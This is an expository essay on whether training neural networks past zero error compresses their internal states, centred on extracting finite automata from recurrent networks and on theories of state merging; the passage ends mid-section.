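# Training past zero error: whether it compresses a network's internal states, and what that means for interpretability

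## What it means to keep training a network that already makes no errors

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to make the network's outputs fit a set of examples. In classification tasks, the network often reaches a point where it labels every training example correctly, and practitioners commonly keep training well past that point. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, called this period the terminal phase of training. They found that the internal activations of image classifiers kept moving toward a more regular pattern throughout this phase, even though the networks' predicted labels for the training images had stopped changing.

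Training past zero error matters for interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, because of a small, unexpected finding in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022). Extracting a correct finite automaton from a recurrent network took much less data after 20 passes through the training set than after 2, though the network scored 100% both times. Merrill and Tsilivis suggested that the extra training had compressed the network's internal states. If that holds generally, anyone who wants a small, readable model of a network has a reason to train the network longer than the task requires.

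### Terms, and an automaton for parity

Training error is the share of training examples that the network labels wrongly. The loss, which training minimizes, measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets, and it can stay above zero when the error is zero. Test accuracy is the share of examples not used in training that the network labels correctly.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one symbol at a time. After each symbol, it computes a new hidden state, a vector of activations, from the old hidden state and the symbol. In the simplest design, the rule is h_new = tanh(U·h_old + V·x), where x is a vector representing the symbol, U and V are weight matrices, and tanh keeps every entry between −1 and 1. A final layer turns the hidden state into an answer. Earlier symbols can affect later answers only through the hidden state.

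A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) also accepts or rejects strings, but it has finitely many states in place of a continuous vector. It has a starting state, one transition for each pair of state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. The DFA accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after reading the whole string. The set of strings it accepts is a regular language.

Take parity: does a string of 0s and 1s contain an odd number of 1s? Two states are enough, Even and Odd. The automaton starts in Even, a 1 switches the state, a 0 leaves it alone, and Odd is the accepting state. On the string 1011 it runs

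Even –1→ Odd –0→ Odd –1→ Even –1→ Odd

and accepts, which is right, since 1011 contains three 1s.

A machine for parity can also be much larger. It could give every string its own state, arranged as a tree that branches at each symbol. For all strings of up to ten symbols, the tree has 2,047 states, most of which duplicate one another. The strings 1, 10 and 111 lead to three different states, but the correct answer is the same for all three whatever symbols follow. For example, appending 1 makes each string even, and appending 11 keeps each odd. Such states are equivalent, and they are redundant when a machine keeps them separate.

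The minimal DFA is the smallest automaton that accepts a given regular language, and each regular language has exactly one, apart from the names of the states. Hopcroft's algorithm finds it by starting with two groups of states, accepting and rejecting, and splitting a group only when some symbol sends its members to different groups. In a complete machine for parity, no split happens because a 0 keeps every state in its group and a 1 sends every state to the other group. The two groups, odd and even, become the two states above.

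### Two starting points

Networks with zero training error fall into two kinds. The first kind already gives the right answer on new data when the extra training begins. Merrill and Tsilivis's RNNs, for example, trained on strings of 100 symbols and within one or two passes labelled strings of 200 symbols perfectly. As far as tests could show, these networks had already learned the function, and further training simplified only how they encoded it, as when a parity network goes from dozens of redundant states to a few but still gives the same answer for every string.

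The other kind of network fits its training examples but fails on new ones. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained an RNN on parity with all strings of up to ten symbols and extracted an automaton after every training pass. The automaton first grew into the complete tree, which amounts to a list of memorized answers. Its states then merged until a finite number could handle strings of any length, and the loss on longer strings dropped at every length at once. In grokking, test accuracy rises sharply long after training accuracy has peaked. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained transformers on modular addition that memorized their data within 250 steps but generalized only after 6,500 to 21,000.

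If a network already generalizes, training it longer may make the same automaton easier to extract. If it has only memorized its training data, a faithful early extraction gives an automaton that is wrong on new strings, and a later extraction describes a different function. In that case, a smaller automaton from the later extraction is not evidence that the earlier network had become easier to interpret.

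The second situation can also turn into the first. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity network ended with perfect generalization but still had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm then reduced them to two, so the trained network had redundant states that further training might or might not remove.

### What can still change after zero error

Gradient descent replaces the weights w by w − η∇L(w), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η a small step size, the learning rate. The usual losses are smooth and never negative, so a loss of exactly zero is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. The weights then stop changing, and so do the hidden states, which depend only on the weights and the input. (Optimizers with momentum keep changing the weights for a while because they use running averages of past gradients.) Compression after zero error therefore has three candidate causes: remaining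 loss, weight decay, and noise that disturbs the weights.

A network with two weights, a and b, might compute a hidden value a·x and then an output b·a·x. If the target output is x and the loss is (ab − 1)², every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, including a = 4, b = ¼ and a = b = 1. These pairs form a curve called the zero-loss manifold. Every point on it gives the same function but different hidden values. If plain gradient descent reaches (4, ¼), it stays there.

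Classifiers rarely reach zero loss because of the loss function they usually minimize. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The network classifies the example correctly once m is above zero, but the slope of the loss with respect to m is still nonzero, with size e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)).

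| Margin m | Label | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | wrong | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0.1 | right | 0.644 | 0.475 |
| 5 | right | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | right | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

At m = 5 the error is already zero, but the loss and the gradient are both still about 0.0067, and every step raises the margin a little. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, for linear classifiers, this continues indefinitely. Suppose some set of weights labels every example correctly. Moving in that direction raises every margin and lowers every example's loss, so the gradient is not zero at any finite point. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. It falls roughly as 1/t after t steps, while the margins grow only as log t, so reaching a margin of 10 takes about 150 times as many steps as reaching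 5. A network can therefore spend nearly all of a long training run with zero error while its weights are still changing.

On a real computer, rounding can make the loss exactly zero. Standard code adds e^(−m) to 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6, as Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) note in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*. The threshold is about 5.5 in the 16-bit format bf16 and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained networks on modular addition without weight decay and found that test accuracy stopped improving when the rounding set in, which happened earlier with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. A loss function that avoids the rounding let the networks generalize. This is close to a direct test of the principle, but the rounding removes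 only the gradient on the correct class's score. The gradients on the wrong classes remain, so the weights do not freeze completely.

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error can reach exactly zero with finite weights. Van Rossem and Saxe trained their parity network on squared error without weight decay or momentum, and its states began to merge just as the training loss appeared to reach zero. The loss must still have been above zero while the states were moving, because at exactly zero the gradient would also be zero and nothing else would change the weights. A loss that looks like zero on a plot is therefore weak evidence that no error is left to learn from.

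Weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, acts even where the gradient of the loss is zero. At (4, ¼) in the two-weight network, it reduces both weights, so their product ab falls below 1. The gradient then moves the pair back towards the curve, at a slightly different point. Many repetitions bring the weights close to (1, 1). The output hardly changes, but the hidden value falls from 4x to about x. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved that this pattern is general when weight decay is small. The network fits the data quickly, then drifts slowly along the zero-loss manifold towards smaller weights, over times of order 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the decay. Their theorem assumes that the weights would converge without decay. This excludes classifiers that separate their data perfectly, because cross-entropy drives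 their weights to infinity.

The remaining candidate is noise. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random sample of examples, so the estimate fluctuates. This fluctuation vanishes at exactly zero loss, where each example's own gradient is zero, but noise from random changes to the target labels persists. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) analyses how such label noise moves the weights even though it averages to zero. The noise pushes the weights off the zero-loss manifold and the slope of the loss returns them, but because the loss surface is curved, they come back slightly displaced in a consistent direction. The speed of this drift is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so it takes on the order of 1/η² steps to become noticeable.

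Many experiments involve more than one of these causes. Merrill and Tsilivis used AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, on a classification task with a large number of training strings, so we cannot tell from their result alone which cause produced the compression.

### What "compression" can refer to

Researchers use the word for at least five quantities:

- Number of states: how many hidden states remain distinct when any two within a small distance count as one.
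- Spread within a class: how far hidden states of one class lie, on average, from their class mean.
- Rank: how many directions a weight matrix or a set of hidden states uses, often measured softly as effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values.
- Information about the input: how many bits the hidden state carries about which input the network read.
- Description length of the weights: how many bits it takes to write the weights down after coarse rounding.

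The number of states and the average distance between hidden states can change separately. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiment, the number fell while the average distance never did. Checking the distance was useful because uniform shrinking of the whole space would have brought states within the fixed merging distance, lowering the count without any real merging.

Spread within a class and number of states coincide for parity, where each class is a single state of the minimal DFA, but they differ in other languages. One of the languages Merrill and Tsilivis tested contains the strings over a and b that never include aaa. Both a and aa are acceptable, so they belong to the same class, but another a is allowed only after the first. An RNN whose hidden states collapsed fully onto their class means would lose that distinction and start making errors. The same collapse does no harm in the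 last layer of an image classifier, because there is no further input to process.

Tighter clustering does not necessarily reduce the information a hidden state carries about the input. Suppose a parity network receives one of the 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, each equally likely. With a separate hidden state for every string, the hidden state carries about 11 bits about the input; with only two states, it carries about 1. If the separate states form two tight clusters but remain distinct, the hidden state still carries about 11 bits. Sakamoto and Sato (2025) note in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* that for continuous inputs the information can be infinite. They add a little random noise to the hidden state before measuring, then prove that the spread within classes sets an upper limit on the information that is irrelevant to the label.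 The limit depends on how much noise they add.

The measures also differ in when they change. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) found that the effective rank of a network's embedding (the matrix that turns input symbols into vectors) kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the network generalized. The description-length measure that Truong credits to DeMoss and colleagues falls at generalization, and a measure of periodic structure in another group's work settles 500 to 3,000 steps before generalization.

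Some apparent compression comes only from how it is measured. Mehendale and Chopra trained a small network with one hidden layer on addition modulo 97 and counted how many of the 128 directions in its first weight matrix they had to keep to preserve 99% of its test accuracy. Between steps 11,000 and 20,000, this count fell from 119 to 65, but the number needed to keep the outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at 122. The margins had grown, so the outputs could change more before any predicted label changed. Over the next 80,000 steps, the effective rank of the same matrix fell from about 115 to 104, while the accuracy-based count rose from 65 to 89.

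## Extracting a finite automaton from a recurrent network, and the effect of longer training

Counting the states of a recurrent network requires a rule for when two hidden states are the same. Merrill and Tsilivis took theirs from grammatical inference, the study of how to reconstruct a formal language from example strings. Their method, state merging, starts with an automaton that is far too large and merges pairs of states that the rule treats as the same until no such pairs remain. How strong their finding about longer training is depends a good deal on how this merging works.

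### State merging, step by step

The method needs a trained network's hidden state after each prefix of a string and the network's decision to accept or reject that prefix.

1. Sample some strings. Merrill and Tsilivis mostly used strings of ten symbols, about half of them drawn from the language and the rest random.
2. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for every prefix of every sampled string.
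3. Label each state accepting or rejecting according to the network's decision, whether or not that decision is right.
4. Attach to each state the hidden state that the network holds after reading the prefix.
5. Merge two states if their labels agree and the cosine similarity of their hidden states exceeds 1 − κ. The merged state takes the transitions of both but keeps the hidden state of only one, so the order of merging can affect the result.
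6. When no pair passes the test, minimize the automaton with Hopcroft's algorithm.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, regardless of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The tolerance κ was usually 0.01, which allows an angle of about 8 degrees.

Steps 5 and 6 both shrink the automaton, but only merging lets it generalize. Hopcroft's algorithm never changes which strings an automaton accepts, so if we applied it directly to the tree, the result would still reject every string outside the sample. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle strings of any length.

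The language (ab)* contains the empty string, ab, abab and so on. Suppose the sample consists of abab and aa, and the network has only two hidden units, so an angle describes the direction of each hidden state. The table gives made-up angles for an early and a late stage of training. The network labels every prefix correctly at both stages.

| Prefix | Decision | Angle, early | Angle, late |
|---|---|---|---|
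| (empty) | accept | 0° | 0° |
| a | reject | 90° | 90° |
| ab | accept | 20° | 5° |
| aba | reject | 110° | 94° |
| abab | accept | 40° | 3° |
| aa | reject | 200° | 200° |

In the late network, the three accepting states lie within 5 degrees of one another and merge. So do the states for a and aba. The state for aa stays separate, but no path leads from it to an accepting state, so minimization drops it. This leaves a two-state automaton. Reading a moves it from the accepting state to the other state, and reading b moves it back. It accepts ababab, although no sampled string was that long.

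In the early network, the closest two states with matching labels are 20 degrees apart, so no states merge. The extracted automaton accepts only the empty string, ab and abab, even if the network classifies every string correctly.

Extraction can also succeed between these extremes. If only ab and abab were close enough to merge, the automaton would have five states, but it would contain the necessary loop, and minimization would reduce it to the correct two. A network can therefore keep many redundant states and still yield the right automaton, as long as the sample includes a pair of strings that closes each loop when merged. Larger samples and more tightly clustered hidden states both make this more likely, so a more compressed network should need fewer strings.

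Merging the empty prefix with ab gives the new state two transitions on the symbol a, one to the state for a and one to the state for aba. In standard state merging, merging two states also requires merging the states they lead to on the same symbol, according to *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), a paper on a software library for learning automata. Merrill and Tsilivis instead merge those successor states only if they also pass the similarity test. If they fail, the automaton becomes nondeterministic, meaning that one symbol can lead from a state to several states, and it has to be converted into an equivalent DFA.

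The forced merges also help detect incorrect merges. In the language of strings without aaa, merging a with aa would force aa to merge with aaa, which has the opposite label, so a standard algorithm would reject the merge. Merrill and Tsilivis's rule checks the labels of only a and aa, so it would merge them if their hidden states were close enough. States with the same label aren't necessarily equivalent, so the method depends on the hidden states to distinguish them.

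### When close hidden states must be the same state

Merrill and Tsilivis give a condition under which merging similar states is safe. If every tanh unit is near −1 or 1, the hidden state is near a corner of a cube. A network that moves only between corners has finitely many states, and its update rule works like the transition function of a DFA. The condition (their Proposition 1) guarantees that the similarity test never merges states from different corners.

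Let the network have d units, and rescale each hidden state to length 1, so that the corners have entries of ±1/√d. Suppose two hidden states each lie within a distance ε of their corners. If their cosine similarity is at least 1 − κ, and

√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε),

then they share a corner.

For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2(1 − cosine), so the two hidden states are at most √(2κ) apart. Each hidden state is within ε of its corner, so by the triangle inequality the two corners are at most 2ε + √(2κ) apart. Different corners differ in the sign of at least one entry, which puts them at least 2/√d apart. If 2ε + √(2κ) < 2/√d, the two corners must therefore be the same.

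With 100 units, different corners are at least 0.2 apart. At κ = 0.01, the two hidden states can be up to 0.141 apart, which leaves 0.059 for the distances from the hidden states to their corners, or about 0.029 each. This limit is so strict that a hidden state with 99 units exactly at ±1 and the last at 0.7 would be slightly too far from its corner. A smaller κ loosens the limit (to about 0.078 at κ = 0.001) but makes the test harder to pass.

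States that meet the 0.029 limit and share a corner are at most 0.059 apart, so their cosine is at least 0.998 and they always pass the test. The test therefore sorts hidden states that meet the limit exactly by corner. Several corners may still be equivalent, and Hopcroft's algorithm merges them.

Merrill and Tsilivis found that a small κ followed by minimization was enough, and they did not choose κ by measuring how saturated their networks were. Proposition 1 therefore explains why the method can work but does not show that any particular automaton they extracted is correct. Because of the rescaling, the condition measures how even the units are in size, so a hidden state whose units all have size 0.3 lands exactly on a corner, just as if they all had size 1.

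### Clustering and queries

An older approach groups the hidden states before building the automaton. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Wang, Zhang and colleagues recorded a network's hidden states as it read test strings, then divided them into K groups with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres. Each group becomes a state of the automaton. On each symbol, a state transitions to the group that its members most often reach. A minimization step then removes redundant states.

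The user has to choose K in advance. If K is smaller than the number of states required, the extracted automaton can't be correct. Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each of seven languages and tried every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. On average, 75% of extractions gave a fully correct automaton, and the rate for individual languages ranged from 50% to 100%. Small values of K caused many of the failures.

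Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, instead used the L* algorithm, which learns an automaton by sending two kinds of query to a teacher. For a membership query, the teacher must determine whether a given string belongs to the language. Here the network is the teacher, and running it on the string gives the answer. For an equivalence query, the teacher receives a complete candidate automaton and must either confirm it or supply a string that the automaton misclassifies.

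L* assigns two prefixes to different states only when appending some string to both makes the network accept one and reject the other. In the (ab)* example, the network rejects both a and aa. Appending b gives ab, which it accepts, and aab, which it rejects, so a and aa need separate states.

Nobody has a practical way to answer equivalence queries exactly for an RNN. Weiss and colleagues approximate them by dividing the network's hidden states into regions, starting with a single region, and building a second automaton from the regions. When the two automata disagree on a string, they run it through the network to see which automaton is wrong. If the L* candidate is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample. If the regions are too coarse, a classifier splits one of them in two. This procedure extracted the correct automaton for each of the seven languages in under two seconds, from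 networks with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a more elaborate design than the tanh RNN.

L* always constructs a minimal automaton, so two networks that compute the same function should give the same result, even if one has hundreds of redundant hidden states and the other has none. L* is therefore good for checking which function a network has learned, but it can't detect compression. The number of states left after merging but before minimization does depend on redundancy, so Merrill and Tsilivis could use it to study training.

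### The experiment on seven languages

Merrill and Tsilivis trained tanh RNNs with 100 units on the Tomita languages, a standard benchmark of seven regular languages over two symbols. They used 100,000 training strings, with a label for every prefix, and measured generalization on a development set of 1,000 longer strings. Development accuracy reached 100% in the first or second epoch (pass through the training data), and they continued training to about epoch 22.

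The main comparison used prefix trees built from 300 strings of ten symbols. Such a tree has at most 1,111 states. The extracted automata were then tested on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols.

| Tomita language | States in minimal DFA | Accuracy, state merging | Accuracy, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only a's | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2: ab repeated | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3: no odd run of a's followed by an odd run of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
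| 4: no aaa | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 5: even number of a's and of b's | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6: as many a's as b's, modulo 3 | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| 7: b's, then a's, then b's, then a's (any run may be empty) | 4 | 99.62% | 57.35% |

The accuracies are averages over five samples of strings, and the state counts exclude the dead state, from which no string can be accepted. For Tomita 7, state merging found the exact automaton in three of the five samples. The k-means baseline, with K = 20, did little better than chance and produced an automaton with a single state.

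This gap probably exaggerates the weakness of k-means. Wang and colleagues used the same seven languages, and at least half of their k-means extractions succeeded for each language, including Tomita 7. Their networks had a different design, with weights that act on products of hidden units and input symbols, so the poor score may be due more to the network or the implementation than to clustering itself.

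Other researchers have also used state merging successfully. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended it to real-number inputs, using the same test of labels and cosine similarity. After correcting errors in an earlier implementation, they extracted automata of the right size for all seven Tomita languages, each in full agreement with its network. Because they succeeded on Tomita 7, the failures on that language do not seem to be inherent in the merging rule. They did not compare shorter with longer training.

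The table cannot show an effect of longer training either, because every checkpoint used for it came from the final epoch. Merrill and Tsilivis selected the checkpoint with the best development accuracy, choosing the latest if there was a tie. Their evidence for the effect comes from separate comparisons.

On Tomita 6, the network at epoch 20 needed far fewer strings than the network at epoch 2. The paper reports similar behaviour for the other languages.

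Merrill and Tsilivis also extracted an automaton after each epoch and counted its states. For Tomita 1 to 6, the count before minimization tended to fall as training went on, though with sudden upward spikes. The count after minimization fell to the size of the minimal DFA. They called this implicit merging, meaning that training itself seemed to draw together hidden states that play the same role. They suggested saturation as one possible explanation, since their networks' weights kept growing.

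### How far the result can be trusted

The comparison of epochs 2 and 20 averages over only three random seeds, and the main table over only five. These seeds change just the strings in the prefix tree, so they measure how much the result varies across repeated extractions from the same network. Variation between networks trained from different starting weights matters more for a claim about training, and these seeds don't measure it.

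Tomita 7 is an exception. In a separate test with sampled strings of 15 symbols, the method first found the minimal DFA with 135 strings, but even 500 did not always suffice. Tomita 5 needed only about 25 strings of ten symbols.

The network at epoch 2 may also not have quite learned the language. A perfect score on 1,000 strings is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Weiss and colleagues often found simple mistakes in networks with perfect test scores. One such network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings but accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. If the epoch-2 network made errors of this kind, longer training may have helped by correcting them, even if it did not simplify the encoding.

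If development accuracy covers every prefix, as the training labels do, I would not put much weight on this for very short strings, because 1,000 strings would then include most of the shortest ones as prefixes. It would be easy to check by running both networks on all 2,047 strings of up to ten symbols, or by applying L* to both. Merrill and Tsilivis do not report doing either.

An earlier experiment suggests that training time has a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues trained separate networks for different numbers of epochs and extracted an automaton from each with k-means. On Tomita 3, the automaton was already correct at epoch 10, when the network scored 99% on its test set; the network did not reach 100% until epoch 40. On the other two grammars, the automaton and the network first became correct at the same checkpoint, which was epoch 40 for Tomita 4 and epoch 800 for Tomita 5. They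 concluded that training time has only a limited effect on extraction.

The two results are compatible. In the runs on these three languages, extraction succeeded at every checkpoint where the network was perfect, so further training could not improve the success rate. Merrill and Tsilivis measured how many strings a correct extraction needs, which can keep falling after extraction begins to succeed. Longer training may therefore reduce the number of strings needed without making extraction possible where it previously failed.

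The largest study of how hidden states cluster leaves the question open. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages and checked whether each cluster of hidden states corresponded to a single state of the minimal automaton. Clusters became purer as accuracy rose during training. In the three networks they plotted, the rank correlation between accuracy and cluster impurity was between −0.87 and −0.96, but this covers the period in which the networks were still learning the task. Citing Merrill and Tsilivis, they kept training until accuracy had been perfect for three epochs in a row, hoping for better clusters. They left the effect of overtraining to future work.

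### The count depends on the threshold

Merrill and Tsilivis show how much the tolerance κ matters by extracting automata at several values of κ for Tomita 2, the language (ab)* used above. At κ = 0.5, too many states merge, and the resulting two-state automaton accepts only the empty string. It rejects ab, which the network accepts, so the label test did not keep the automaton faithful to the network even on a very short string. At κ = 0.4, the automaton is correct and almost minimal. At κ = 0.01, it is correct but highly redundant, and minimization reduces it to two states. The fall in the number of states over training might look quite different at another tolerance.

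The paper is also inconsistent about the value of κ. The text gives κ = 0.01 unless otherwise stated, but the caption to the comparison of epochs 2 and 20 gives κ = 0.99. That value would merge any two states with matching labels and an angle of less than about 89 degrees between them. Since κ = 0.5 was already far too loose for Tomita 2, the caption more likely gives the similarity threshold, 1 − κ = 0.99, which would agree with the text.

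Under the cosine similarity test, greater saturation can raise the number of states as well as lower it. Suppose two hidden states of 100 units agree in 99 units, all at ±1, and differ in the last, which is 0.5 in one state and −0.5 in the other. Their cosine is 0.995, so they pass the test at κ = 0.01, even if the sign of the last unit determines the network's answer. If training then pushes that unit to 1 and −1, the cosine drops to 0.98 and the states count as two. This may have contributed to the upward spikes, which Merrill and Tsilivis do not explain.

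Methods that use ordinary distance are also sensitive to the choice of threshold. For their parity network, van Rossem and Saxe treated two hidden states as one when they were closer than a hundredth of the hidden states' standard deviation. When they counted states in a transformer, they set the threshold at 1.25 times the largest distance at the start of training. With a much larger threshold, the count stayed at one throughout training, and with a much smaller one, it stayed at the maximum possible number.

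Muškardin and colleagues found the same sensitivity on a larger scale. One of their clustering methods, DBSCAN, links vectors that lie within a chosen radius of each other. Raising the radius from 0.25 to 2 cut the average number of clusters from 210 to 69, still far more than the eight or nine states that the minimal automata had on average. When k-means used as many clusters as the minimal automaton has states, 49 of the 1,350 networks gave a perfect match. With eight times as many clusters, 783 did. This suggests that the networks keep redundant states, but finer clusters also make a match easier to achieve. One method produced up to about 1,500 clusters from 2,500 vectors, and clusters that small are almost certain to be pure.

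### Does the automaton belong to the network or to the observer?

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that extraction methods can find finite automata that are not really there. Two hidden states are equivalent only if the network behaves the same way from both on every possible future input, but clustering methods group states that are close together, and close states can lead to very different behavior later.

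Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three tanh units and hand-picked weights. A thousand hidden states started within a ball of radius 0.01. After seven steps they lay on both sides of the boundary between the two outputs, and after fifty they had spread over the whole region the network's states occupy. Smaller clusters only delay the problem, because the states in any cluster eventually separate.

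Wang and colleagues replied that extraction hardly depends on initial conditions, since networks trained from ten random starting hidden states all gave correct automata when K was large enough. But comparing separately trained networks answers a somewhat different question from Kolen's, which was what happens to nearby states as one network runs.

Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, test this more directly. They added a little noise to the activation function during training, and the units saturated to compensate. When they randomly disturbed the hidden states, the states returned to their original clusters, and the networks remained stable on arbitrarily long strings. So at least some trained networks do not behave like Kolen's example. It is less clear whether this holds for networks trained without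 noise, such as those of Merrill and Tsilivis, but their perfect scores on strings of 200 symbols rule out frequent divergence that affects the answer within that length.

Kolen's other argument is about the choice of partition. Imagine a dot on a spinning wheel and an observer who notes at regular intervals whether it is on the left or the right. Together, the records from many wheel speeds form a language that requires a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than any finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language requires a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still. The wheel is the same in both cases, so the apparent complexity comes from how the observer divides the circle.

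The minimized automaton can be tested by comparing it with the network on new strings. If the two agree on strings much longer than those in the sample, the automaton describes the network's behaviour, whatever partition produced it. The number of states before minimization can't be tested this way. Redundant states give the same outputs by definition, so the network's behaviour doesn't determine how many there are, and any count depends on a choice of distance and threshold. The case for implicit merging would be stronger if the count fell over training across a wide range of κ, and with ordinary distance as well as cosine similarity.

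## Why gradient descent can merge states that behave alike

Merrill and Tsilivis named implicit merging and suggested that saturation might play a part, but they had no theory of it. Van Rossem and Saxe derive merging from gradient descent, without relying on weight decay, noise or saturating units. Their theory predicts which pairs of hidden states should merge and under what training conditions.

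### Two ways to correct an output

A hidden state with 100 units has so many possible values that different strings are very unlikely to produce the same vector by chance. Suppose that in a parity network the strings 1 and 10 have nearby hidden states. Both strings have odd parity, but the network gives the right answer only for 1. Gradient descent can reduce the error on 10 by changing the output layer, so that the same hidden state gives a different answer, or by changing the recurrent weights, so that the hidden state moves. The output varies continuously with the hidden state, so moving the state for 10 towards the state for 1 also moves its output towards the right answer. If the two strings needed different answers, their states would have to move apart, because the output layer gives only one answer for each hidden state.

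*When Representations Align* (Van Rossem and Saxe, 2024) introduced this argument for feedforward networks, which process their whole input at once. In a recurrent network, each hidden state must also lead to the right answers after every continuation of the string.

### The two-state model

Take two strings with nearby hidden states h₁ and h₂, and suppose the training data contain N continuations that follow both strings, counting the empty one. For each continuation i, some smooth function turns the hidden state into an output. Close to the midpoint of h₁ and h₂, a linear approximation of that function is accurate enough:

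output from h₁ = ȳᵢ − ½Mᵢ(h₂ − h₁)

output from h₂ = ȳᵢ + ½Mᵢ(h₂ − h₁)

Here ȳᵢ is the output at the midpoint, and the matrix Mᵢ holds the slopes, which determine how fast the output changes as the hidden state moves.

The model then leaves out the network's weights and applies gradient descent directly to h₁, h₂, every ȳᵢ and every Mᵢ as free variables, with squared error as the loss. The justification is that a large enough network can approximate any smooth function, so its weights should not much restrict what happens at two points. The weights do affect how fast each variable moves, so the model includes two effective learning rates, 1/τ_h for the hidden states and 1/τ_y for the slopes. The steps are infinitely small, and there is no noise or regularization.

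In the simplest case, the hidden state is a single number, there is one continuation, and both strings have the same target. If the gap between the hidden states is a and the slope is b, the two outputs differ by ab. The midpoint output moves to the target independently of a and b. The remaining error disappears when ab = 0, much as the two-weight network in the first section reached zero loss when ab = 1.

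Gradient descent shrinks a at a rate proportional to ab²/τ_h and b at a rate proportional to a²b/τ_y. As a result, a² and R·b² always fall by the same amount, where R = τ_y/τ_h, so whichever starts smaller reaches zero first. If a² reaches zero first, the hidden states merge. If R·b² reaches zero first, the hidden states stay apart but give the same output, because the output becomes flat between them.

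With N continuations, R = Nτ_y/τ_h. Each slope matrix receives a gradient only from its own continuation, which supplies 1/N of the pair's loss, while the hidden states receive gradients from all N. With more continuations, the slope matrices therefore change more slowly relative to the hidden states, which favours merging.

For the general case, let D be the squared distance between the hidden states, P the squared difference between their predicted outputs, and T the squared difference between their target outputs, with P and T averaged over the continuations. If the states move only straight towards or away from each other, the quantity D − R·P/D stays constant during training. (In the one-number case it equals a² − R·b².) Its starting value is

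A_high = D₀ − R·P₀/D₀.

Once the pair fits its targets, P equals T, so D² − A_high·D − R·T = 0. The positive solution is the final squared distance:

D_final = A_high/2 + √(A_high²/4 + A_low²), where A_low = √(R·T).

A_high measures the initial distance relative to the initial slopes, so it depends on the random initial weights. A_low depends on how much the two strings' targets differ. The names come from the 2024 theory, in which the final distance depends mainly on A_high when the initial weights are large and on A_low when they are small.

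The states merge if D_final is zero. This requires A_low = 0, meaning that the targets agree after every shared continuation, and A_high < 0. (At A_high = 0 the states still converge, but much more slowly.)

### The same pair with two outcomes

An equivalent pair has T = 0. If its initial squared distance is 1 and its initial squared output difference is 0.5, then A_high is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when R = 1, and 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 when R = 4. Because A_high stays constant, P = D(D − A_high)/R gives the output difference at each stage as the states approach each other.

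| Squared distance D | Squared output difference P, R = 1 | Squared output difference P, R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.188 | 0.328 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.25 | not reached | 0.078 |
| 0 | not reached | 0 |

With R = 1, the loss reaches zero when the squared distance is still 0.5. The distance has then fallen only from 1 to about 0.71, and further training cannot reduce it because the gradient is zero. With R = 4, the states merge. Both cases end with zero loss and the same outputs, so zero loss alone does not imply merging.

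The sign of A_high also depends only on conditions at the start of training. Within this model, longer training can bring a merger closer to completion, but it cannot merge a pair that started with A_high above zero. Weight decay or noise might still merge such a pair.

Mergers in the model also finish late. When R = 4 and the states are already close, P is about D/4. By the time the distance has fallen to a hundredth of its starting value, P is about 20,000 times smaller than at the start, and so is the pair's loss if the midpoint outputs are already correct. On an ordinary plot, the loss would look like zero well before then. This may partly explain why the states in the parity experiment seemed to merge just as the training loss vanished.

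### Which pairs should merge

Small initial weights make A_high more likely to be negative. Each symbol the network reads then shrinks the differences between hidden states, multiplying squared distances by some average factor G below 1. If the shorter of two strings has m symbols, their squared distance starts out roughly proportional to G^m. The squared slopes shrink in the same way with the length n of the shortest continuation. Van Rossem and Saxe turn this into an approximate condition for a pair whose targets always agree:

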